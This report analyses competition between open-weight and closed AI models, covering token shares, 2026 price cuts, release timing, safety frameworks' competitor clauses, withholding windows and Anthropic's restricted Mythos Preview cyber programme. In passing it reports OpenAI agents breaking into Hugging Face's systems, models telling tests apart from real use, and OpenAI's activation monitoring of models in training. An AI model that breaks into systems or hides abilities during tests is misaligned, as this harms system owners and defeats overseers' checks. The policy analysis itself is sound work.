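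Before that shift, Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech studied OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models handled nearly 80% of tokens, although open models achieved about 90% of their performance and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan's summary. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving customers to better-value open models would save about $25 billion a year, value that Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, described as "left on the table". Taboga's explanation is that customers buy a service, which includes tools, support and a company they can hold liable as well as the weights.

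Other work on the same marketplace gives mixed evidence on whether open and closed models compete. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. Customers used expensive closed models for valuable tasks and cheap open ones for bulk work. The price figure comes from comparing different models, though, so it does not show how customers respond when one model's price changes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study in which the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace rose and fell with their relative price and capability, as one would expect if they compete.

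OpenRouter data published by CNBC in July 2026 showed that Chinese models had handled more than 30% of business tokens every week since early February, with a peak of 46% in June, compared with 4.5% a year earlier. AI Central's *The Undercut* reports that Lindy, which sells AI automation, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by running 1,200 agents on Chinese models. In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

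The US House committees on homeland security and on competition with China investigated the same shift for seven months and published their report in November 2026. They found that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August had gone to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren (2026) notes that the committees did not calculate what it costs a company to host the models itself. OpenRouter does not record self-hosted use, so the committees warned that its figures could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are.

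The committees also questioned three companies. Airbnb runs customer support on Alibaba's Qwen, DoorDash uses several Chinese models, and Anysphere built the coding model for its Cursor product on Kimi K2.5. All three said they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and Airbnb complained that closed models gave it "limited flexibility". None cited refusals by closed models as a reason. Cursor, which SpaceX now owns, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

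OpenRouter gives a narrow view of the market. Its customers are few and have already chosen a service that makes switching easy. It handled 58 trillion tokens in one week of July, while Fireworks, a single company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

A developer's share of tokens is also a poor guide to its share of revenue. In Nagle and Yue's data, a million tokens cost $1.86 on closed models and $0.23 on open ones. With 80% of the tokens, closed models would have taken about 97% of the spending. If the same prices had applied in July 2026, the four American companies would have taken roughly 70% of the spending with 23% of the tokens. This is only an illustration, because prices have since changed a great deal, but it shows how a developer can lose most of the traffic and keep most of the revenue. 80,000 Hours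 reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### Price cuts after Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. R1 had cost a small fraction of o1's price, but K3 cost roughly half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, and used a lot of tokens to reach an answer. Taboga compared the cost of running every test in Artificial Analysis's main index. K3 cost $2,437, 29% less than Sol but more than three times as much as GLM-5.2. Chinese prices were rising. Moonshot charged over 3.5 times as much for K3's output as for its predecessor's, and DeepSeek had warned of a large increase, according to Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026).

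Investors seem to have expected K3 to hurt other Chinese developers most. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell 35%, and shares in MiniMax fell 17%. Futures tied to the expected share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0% and 1.8%, though few people trade them. Renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also moved markets that week.

American developers then cut several prices within ten weeks.

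| Date (2026) | Change (dollars per million tokens, input / output) | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, from 1 / 6 to 0.20 / 1.20 | Greater efficiency |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-range model, from 2.50 / 15 to 2 / 12 | Greater efficiency |
| 10 August | Anthropic cancels a planned 50% rise for Claude Sonnet 5, which stays at 2 / 10 | Predictable costs for businesses |
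| 13 August | Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash at 0.75 / 3.75, half its predecessor's price, until January | None reported |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol from 5 / 30 to 4 / 20 for three months | Greater efficiency |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 at 4 / 20, down from 5 / 25 for Opus 5 | The model needs less computing power |

OpenAI and Anthropic did not attribute any of these changes to K3, but IT之家 described the July cuts as a response to K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Huxiu reported that most commentators saw the August changes as a response to cheap Chinese models and to competition among American ones. CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* mentioned pressure from GLM-5.2 rather than K3, along with customers' complaints about their bills.

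OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the two July price cuts, 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, to efficiency gains that the company was passing on to customers. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, on OpenAI's developer forum, lists 20% lower serving costs and over 15% better efficiency in generating tokens. If the two gains multiply, each token costs OpenAI about 30% less to produce. That would cover the cut to Terra but leave most of the cut to Luna unexplained, so OpenAI either gave up margin or had savings that it did not list.

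The Luna cut was also much faster than the usual decline. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices for the cheapest class of models halve every 1.1 years. At that rate, an 80% fall takes about two and a half years. OpenAI cut Luna's price by that much three weeks after launching the model, according to Axios. Competition is the most likely explanation.

K3 probably didn't prompt Luna's price cut, because Luna was already much cheaper than K3. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points instead to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which went on sale in April at $0.14 and $0.28. OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task also included the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Woolf notes that Luna would have lost to it at its old price. K3 is more likely to have influenced the prices of Terra, whose output had cost the same as K3's before becoming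 a fifth cheaper, and Sol, whose price moved closer to K3's five weeks after K3 appeared. But Woolf also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to each other's cuts, and both released new models on 22 September, so nobody can separate K3's effect from that of their competition with each other.

Prices changed least for the most expensive models, where K3 had not forced down the price of new text. Anthropic kept Claude Fable 5.1 at the $10 and $50 it had charged for Fable 5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same price in September. Anthropic did make a 75% cut to its charge for rereading text that Fable has already processed. Coding agents reread the whole conversation at every step, so Woolf estimates that the cut made Fable about 70% cheaper for such work.

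### How much revenue withholding puts at risk

Suppose a developer earns *R* a year, a share *s* of that comes from customers who need the withheld ability, and a share *m* of those customers leave because it is withheld. The developer then loses *R* × *s* × *m* a year. With $65 billion in revenue, and invented values of 2% for *s* and 50% for *m*, the loss is $650 million, or 1% of revenue.

For an ability below the floor, *m* can be high, because customers can find the same ability elsewhere at a lower price, and the 2026 data show that many of them will move. A narrow block still loses the developer little, because few businesses need help with building a working attack or handling a pathogen, so *s* is small. The lost sales are also worth less, because open-weight competition has already pushed prices down towards what the models cost to run. Blocks that catch honest requests lose the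 developer more money, since they raise *s* by affecting security firms and laboratories with large budgets. Even so, the customers who left closed models in 2026 mostly left over price and flexibility, and removing a safeguard would not have kept them.

No open-weight model offers abilities above the floor, so *m* depends on closed rivals. If they also withhold an ability, almost no customers leave, and the developer loses only the sales that the ability would have brought. If a rival sells it, customers can switch at once, and OpenAI and Anthropic already match each other's prices within days or weeks.

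Holding back an entire model above the floor costs much more, because closed developers can charge the most there. Fable 5.1's output costs more than three times as much as Kimi K3's. If a flagship brought in 30% of a $65 billion business, a three-month delay would put up to $4.9 billion at risk, less whatever customers spent on the developer's older models. The 30% is invented, but the comparison with $650 million a year holds for a wide range of values. A closed developer can therefore afford to block a few dangerous abilities, whether they are above or below the floor, but unilaterally delaying a whole flagship is expensive even when no open-weight model comes close to it.

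## What open releases did to release dates, safety testing and safeguards

When competition leads a closed developer to cut its prices, the developer bears the cost. If it also releases models sooner, tests them for less time or loosens its safeguards, the public bears some of the risk. If open-weight models lead developers to make these safety changes, they weaken restraint even over abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

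In a few cases, a company has said that an open-weight model changed its plans. More often, the only evidence of influence is that a closed developer acted soon after an open release, and the developer gave another reason or none. Some claims of influence have neither kind of evidence.

### Release dates after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Eight days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model's performance for its price and promised that OpenAI would do better. "We will pull up some releases", he added, according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. He did not name the releases, but BGR guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. Windows Central reported that he also planned to keep following OpenAI's existing research roadmap.

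A release is early only if it comes before the company's planned date. OpenAI had given rough release dates for two models before R1 came out, so their actual release dates can be compared with those.

| Release | What OpenAI had announced before R1 | Launch in 2025 | Earlier than planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | In December, "around the end of January"; on 17 January, in about two weeks | 31 January | No |
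| Deep research, a tool that writes reports from web sources | No date | 2 February | Unknown |
| GPT-4.5 | No date | 27 February | Unknown |
| o3 | Shortly after o3-mini | 16 April | No, later |

OpenAI launched o3-mini when Altman had said it would, and o3 eleven weeks later. In February, Altman had cancelled the separate launch of o3, planning to fold it into GPT-5, but he changed his mind in April.

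Deep research is the best candidate for an early launch because it appeared five days after Altman's post, but it must have been almost finished by then, so OpenAI can't have gained much time. OpenAI had more time to bring GPT-4.5 forward. It came out ten days after xAI's Grok 3 and three days after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both are closed models, so if OpenAI did hurry GPT-4.5, closed rivals are at least as likely a reason as R1. Altman said he intended to bring releases forward, but the claim that R1 changed a release date is unsupported.

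### The decision to publish gpt-oss

R1 had a clearer effect on what OpenAI gave away. When Altman took questions on Reddit on 31 January, someone asked whether he would consider publishing OpenAI's research. He was in favour and said he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority". Asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, he replied that OpenAI would build better models but would have less of a lead than in previous years.

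Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish the weights of a language model, which became gpt-oss. He wrote that the company had thought about it for a long time and that it now felt important. He did not mention DeepSeek, so the link to R1 is inferred from timing. The inference is fairly strong, because Meta had been releasing the weights of its Llama models since 2023 and OpenAI did not announce plans to follow until ten weeks after R1.

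OpenAI then postponed the release twice. In June, Altman moved it to later in the summer because of an unexpected research result, not for safety reasons. In July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were released. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks after the date planned in July.

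Moonshot and Alibaba released strong open-weight models while OpenAI was still testing, which gave it a reason to hurry, but it took the extra time anyway. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, also supported more testing. It lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new assessment, and it gives fine-tuning as an example of how testers should imitate attackers when the weights will be public. OpenAI's researchers later fine-tuned gpt-oss this way.

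The pressure to publish therefore does not seem to have shortened the model's safety tests.

### Release dates after Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, was 95 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's count, compared with 130 days for R1. If strong open releases make closed developers hurry, K3 should have had that effect.

No closed developer appears to have promised earlier releases this time, and OpenAI slowed down. On 18 August, a month after K3's debut, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said it had slowed down because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July and because early evidence suggested that its next model,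 Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It did not mention K3 or competition from open models.

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its new safety requirements slow its releases. Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, by six weeks for its new frontier models. It told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

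Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the leading companies in August to racing drivers held behind a safety car. He also listed less flattering explanations for the slowdown. The companies might want to keep newcomers out or curb their spending before going public, or they might be short of computing power. If any of these is right, the slowdown is weaker evidence of caution, but it still does not show that K3 sped anything up.

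The comparison with R1 is imperfect. The Hugging Face break-in came to light in the same month as K3, and without it OpenAI might have hurried. The pauses also affected training more than launches. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 22 September. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched flagships within ten days of one another, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. The closed launches could have been a response to Moonshot, but closed companies responding to one another would explain them at least as well. No company seems to have given Moonshot as a reason, so the claim that K3 or K3.1 Pro brought closed releases forward is also unsupported.

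### Shorter safety testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April, shortly after these reports and the day before it released o3.

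The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and the rivals it named were Meta, Google and xAI. Of these, only Meta published the weights of its leading models. Shortened testing also predates R1. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May, eight months before R1 was released. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. R1 may have added to the pressure to shorten testing, but it can't have started that pressure. People involved in the testing said competition shortened it, but the claim that open-weight models did so is unsupported.

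In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It therefore built automated evaluations that can keep up with these improvements, while experts continue to carry out slower "deep dives".

Automated tests can compensate for a shorter schedule only if they find what people would have found. That is doubtful for abilities like those that GPT-4's testers took two months to discover. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability before release.

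The April update also removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework. Fortune (2025) described this as making mandatory disinformation tests voluntary. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not argue that propagandists can already use downloadable models.

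Other safeguards grew stronger in the year after R1. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. Most of these measures are voluntary, and companies may not follow the frameworks they publish, but the record does not suggest a general retreat from safeguards.

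### Showing more of a model's reasoning

OpenAI did credit R1 with one change. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it hid the steps the model writes out before answering and showed users only a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek let users read all of R1's steps.

In the Reddit session of 31 January 2025, Altman promised that OpenAI would show a much more helpful and detailed version of its models' reasoning, and he credited R1 with changing the company's mind. On 6 February OpenAI expanded the reasoning that o3-mini displayed. Because Altman named the cause himself, there is little need to infer it from the timing.

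Pressure from closed rivals is a weaker explanation for the change. Google had let users read the reasoning steps of an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, since December 2024, and OpenAI had not done the same.

R1 led OpenAI to give o3-mini users a fuller account of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI still withheld the raw text. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, explained in the same Reddit session that showing everything would help competitors distil the model. In May 2025, Google began showing users less, replacing the full reasoning steps of its Gemini models with summaries.

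### Competitor clauses

Competitor clauses state what a company would allow itself to do if a rival were careless, even if it has not done so. OpenAI has one in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has similar language in its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's equivalent is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that it rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026.

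| Policy | What triggers the provision | Would an open-weight release count? | What the company must show or publish | Has the company invoked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Yes, if OpenAI regards the publisher as a frontier developer | Overall risk does not rise meaningfully; OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's; a public acknowledgement | Not publicly |
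| Anthropic, version 2, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Yes, if it poses a serious risk to the world | An acknowledgement of the overall risk, and a case to the US government for regulation | Not publicly |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations, and then follows them too | It would make that confidence harder to reach | Risk Reports on its models, some with outside review | Not publicly |
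| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Probably | No special announcement | Not publicly |

OpenAI justifies its clause by arguing that a careless rival could make severe harm much more likely everywhere, so OpenAI's own precautions would achieve less. Fortune reported criticism of the company's one-sentence summary, in which OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements". The full clause is stricter, because OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has acted this way and then meet every condition in the table.

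One of the conditions is that OpenAI remain more protective than the other developer, to avoid a race to the bottom. This is a real limit when the rival is closed and has decent filters, but it means little when the rival has published its weights, because users can then switch off every filter and almost any monitoring by OpenAI would satisfy the condition. OpenAI would then have to rely on its judgement that the overall risk had not risen meaningfully, which is a marginal-risk assessment.

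A lab can also check an open-weight model's safeguards more easily, because it can download the model and test it. In its November statement, OpenAI complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", so it would struggle to prove that a closed rival had dropped its safeguards.

OpenAI might already be able to argue that an open-weight model meets the trigger for hacking. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and by Z.ai's own figures the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored higher than Sol on one hacking test and lower on another. OpenAI has not made this argument publicly, and since the clause requires an announcement, the company has probably not invoked it.

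Other companies' models can also influence OpenAI without the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, assesses whether the safeguards on a new model are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This is part of every such assessment and requires no special announcement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so outsiders might learn that an open-weight model had affected a decision, but that would depend on how much OpenAI chose to explain.

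In biology, OpenAI rates a model as High if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a new open-weight release cannot take a model out of the High category, though it can affect how strong OpenAI thinks the safeguards need to be.

The clause may be changed or dropped. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The April 2025 text appears to be the latest published version.

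Anthropic changed its policy more than OpenAI did. The original version, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, now at version 3.4), it attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

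Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 2 of its policy that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that the risk it added would then be small. Anthropic now describes its earlier policy as one that ignored what other developers did, which is not quite accurate given this footnote.

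Version 3 reverses the condition. OpenAI starts from strict safeguards and may loosen them if a rival is careless. Anthropic starts from a plan it expects to carry out whatever others do, and commits to stricter industry-wide measures only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking them too. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because OpenAI must then keep its safeguards unchanged, while Anthropic has no obligation to add the stricter ones.

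A strong open-weight model could keep those stricter commitments out of force for a long time. For instance, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their products will not make individuals significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons. The publisher of an open-weight model can hardly make that case unless the model is incapable of giving such help. The effect depends largely on whether Anthropic considers the publisher a "relevant" developer. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would also no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Moonshot counts as a competitor, a two-month lag might be too short to give Anthropic that lead.

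An open-weight release should have less effect on Anthropic's protections against known chemical and biological weapons. The company plans to keep its current classifiers and access controls, or replace them with something at least as strong, whatever its rivals do. For new types of weapon, it measures how much a model helps relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so later open-weight releases do not change the baseline.

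In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers fall behind careless ones, "has not yet arisen", though it had already rewritten its policy to prepare for it. Anthropic has said that competition changed its written commitments, but it refers to AI developers in general and does not single out those that publish weights, so the claim that open-weight models caused the rewrite is unsupported. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that under the rewritten policy it may still halt development whenever it thinks fit, and it later voluntarily delayed pre-training by six weeks.

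Google DeepMind's provision is the vaguest. In the September 2025 version, the company recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It names no event that would trigger a change and no minimum it would keep. A powerful open-weight release could count as a failure by others to adopt similar safeguards, but so could a careless closed release. Google does not promise to announce when it relies on the provision, so its silence is weaker evidence than OpenAI's that it has not used it.

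### Tighter access in 2026

While these clauses went unused, closed developers tightened access to their strongest models. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations, and OpenAI released Astra in stages. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. Strong open-weight models already existed in both cases, and DeepSeek and Z.ai released more during the year.

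OpenAI also tightened its internal controls. Since August it has required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A rival that skips such monitoring saves that computing power, so OpenAI accepted a disadvantage a month after K3 appeared.

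These controls protect against a model that misbehaves during training, so a strong open-weight rival is a poor reason to drop them. Such a rival can create pressure to cut their budget, but OpenAI did not give in to that pressure in August.

OpenAI even used the spread of capabilities as a reason for precautions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company felt great urgency to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere, according to Axios. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI similarly predicts that advanced hacking abilities are unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long, and concludes that more defenders should have access to advanced tools, but only if they are "trusted actors". OpenAI thus uses the expected rise in the floor to argue for wider access, but not for dropping restrictions for everyone.

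The restrictions on Mythos and Astra are only a partial test of whether open-weight models weaken safeguards, because both models had abilities above the floor, where a closed developer has the most reason to keep its restrictions. The pressure to loosen them should be greatest below the floor, where customers can get the same help elsewhere. The closest example of loosening there is Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor. But Anthropic did not want to block those requests, and a more accurate filter would produce the same result without any pressure from rivals. Clear evidence would be a developer that started answering harmful requests because an open-weight model would answer them anyway. No leading closed developer seems to have announced such a change.

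## Agreements that cover only the lead over open-weight models

Closed developers have put their tightest restrictions on abilities that no open-weight model has. Against deliberate misuse, an agreement among them can do little more than that. They can jointly withhold the lead, but each ability drops out of the lead on the day an open-weight model matches it. (Developers can still usefully agree on how popular chatbots treat their own users, for instance on age limits, because few of those users would switch.)

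### How many months an agreement can buy

Suppose closed developers agree to withhold an ability for *d* months, counted from the day the first of them has it, and an open-weight model matches it after *L* months. The public then goes without the ability for the smaller of the two numbers:

months without public access = min(*d*, *L*)

With *d* = 12 and *L* = 4, the agreement keeps the ability from the public for four months. For the other eight, developers refuse their customers something that anyone can download. With *L* = 7, the agreement keeps the ability from the public for seven months and no longer does so for the last five.

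| Agreed withholding (*d*) | Months without public access if *L* = 4 | Months without public access if *L* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 4 | 6 |
| 12 months | 4 | 7 |

Lengthening the agreement helps only while *d* is smaller than *L*. Once *d* reaches *L*, developers are paying for restraint that stops only people who won't bother to install the open model. At the hypothetical loss of $650 million a year used earlier for a narrow block, eight such months would cost a developer about $430 million.

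Nobody knows *L* in advance. If four months and seven months are equally likely, a five-month agreement buys either four months or five, an average of 4.5. A twelve-month agreement buys an average of 5.5. Developers who are unsure of the lag therefore do better to agree on a long period and end it early if an open-weight model catches up. (*L* may also depend on *d*, since open-weight developers can learn from closed releases.)

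An agreement improves on one developer's own restraint only if a closed rival would otherwise release the ability before an open-weight model matched it. If that rival would release it after *C* months, a developer that holds back alone delays access to the ability by min(*d*, *L*, *C*) months. With *d* = 12, *L* = 7 and *C* = 2, that delay is two months, while an agreement that includes the rival extends it to seven.

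Defenders may get less time than the formula gives, because they can start preparing only when they have access to the ability or at least know what it can do. If a developer keeps a new model to itself for three months and an open-weight model catches up after four, defenders have one month to prepare.

### Why there is usually a window

The formula assumes that a closed developer reaches a dangerous ability before any publisher of open weights does. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this order is likely. Better chips and algorithms keep making training cheaper. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

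Falling costs have an "access effect", which lets developers with small budgets reach a level of performance that only the richest could reach before, and a "performance effect", which lets the richest reach a new level for the same money. If *f*ₜ(*i*) is the performance that an investment of *i* dollars buys at time *t*, a developer reaches a dangerous level *p* once *f*ₜ(*i*) ≥ *p*. Since *f*ₜ rises over time, the biggest spenders reach *p* first, and developers with smaller fixed budgets may eventually reach it too.

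Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights lets others use it without paying to train it. The window for restraint therefore closes when the best-funded publisher of open weights reaches the same capability, even if an attacker couldn't afford the training himself. The paper also describes two other ways leaders can lose the window. Once extra performance stops being useful, smaller developers catch up and leaders have no advantage left to withhold. And a leader that tests its model poorly may discover a dangerous ability only after releasing it.

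The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the window an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks governments should not try to indefinitely prevent dangerous AI abilities from spreading. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls in the same way, often from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming computer within a couple of years.

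Toner wants society to use the buffer to build defences, many of which involve no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends reducing the harm expected from a given spread of an ability. Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access for a limited time, as a deployment agreement does. They could also forecast abilities more clearly, which can add months that no agreement can by letting defenders start work before any model has those abilities.

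Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. She also limits her argument to human misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

Defenders who can use the newest closed models keep some advantage even after the window closes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. At that rate, by the time an open-weight model matches today's best closed model, the newest closed models will be about 1.8 times as capable at hacking if the lag is four months, and 2.8 times if it is seven.

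### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented attempt to use such a window. On 7 April 2026 the company said it would not make the model generally available. Instead it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It also promised them up to $100 million in free usage. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, this time including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October it replaced the scheme with three tiers of access, open to any security professional who qualifies.

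The partners found flaws much faster than before. Within about six weeks, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

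Fixing the flaws was slower, particularly in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source projects, and gave these figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
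| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Nearly seven months after the announcement, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them and under 2% of the candidates. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without saying so and many reports were only weeks old. But a patch protects only the users who install it. The security firm VulnCheck adds that the longer a finding goes unreported, the more likely someone else has already discovered it.

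A shortage of people caused most of the delay. Outside firms had to reproduce each flaw before reporting it, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that repaired their own code were much quicker, using a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### How long the Mythos window lasted

Some critics thought there had never been a window. R Street argued that open-weight models already had the ability in April, relying on tests by the security firms Vidoc and Aisle. But Vidoc used two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, inside an open-source coding tool, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Aisle did test open-weight models, and even the small gpt-oss-20b detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. However, Aisle had given the models the relevant code,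 and finding a flaw there is much easier than searching a whole operating system. Another open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, classified flawed code from OpenBSD as safe.

By early summer, open-weight models were good at spotting some kinds of security flaw. The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 beat Claude-based tools at detecting a common mistake in websites' access controls, at about $0.17 per flaw found. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that Mythos stood out for turning flaws into working attacks and that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

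Kimi K3 came closer in July. According to NIST, it completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. An early version of Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten, and the version that partners received in six. But K3 did not take full control of the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tests, while the strongest American models did so in an average of 20.

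Two months later, GLM-5.3 built almost as many working attacks as Mythos Preview on the same kind of test. For attacks on known flaws, the window had therefore lasted about five months from Anthropic's announcement, and about three months for the organisations that joined in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models in six to twelve months, so the first open-weight rival on this ability arrived sooner than forecast. The window was longer for complete attacks on a network, because K3 succeeded only once in July and was far less reliable than the partners' version.

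GPT-5.6, a closed model that OpenAI released in July, beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench after about three months. If OpenAI had sold that ability to everyone, the public would have had it after three months instead of five. But OpenAI reserved the model's strongest security functions for a programme called Daybreak Trusted Access for Cyber. The two companies had no agreement to restrict access, but because both did so, the effect was much the same.

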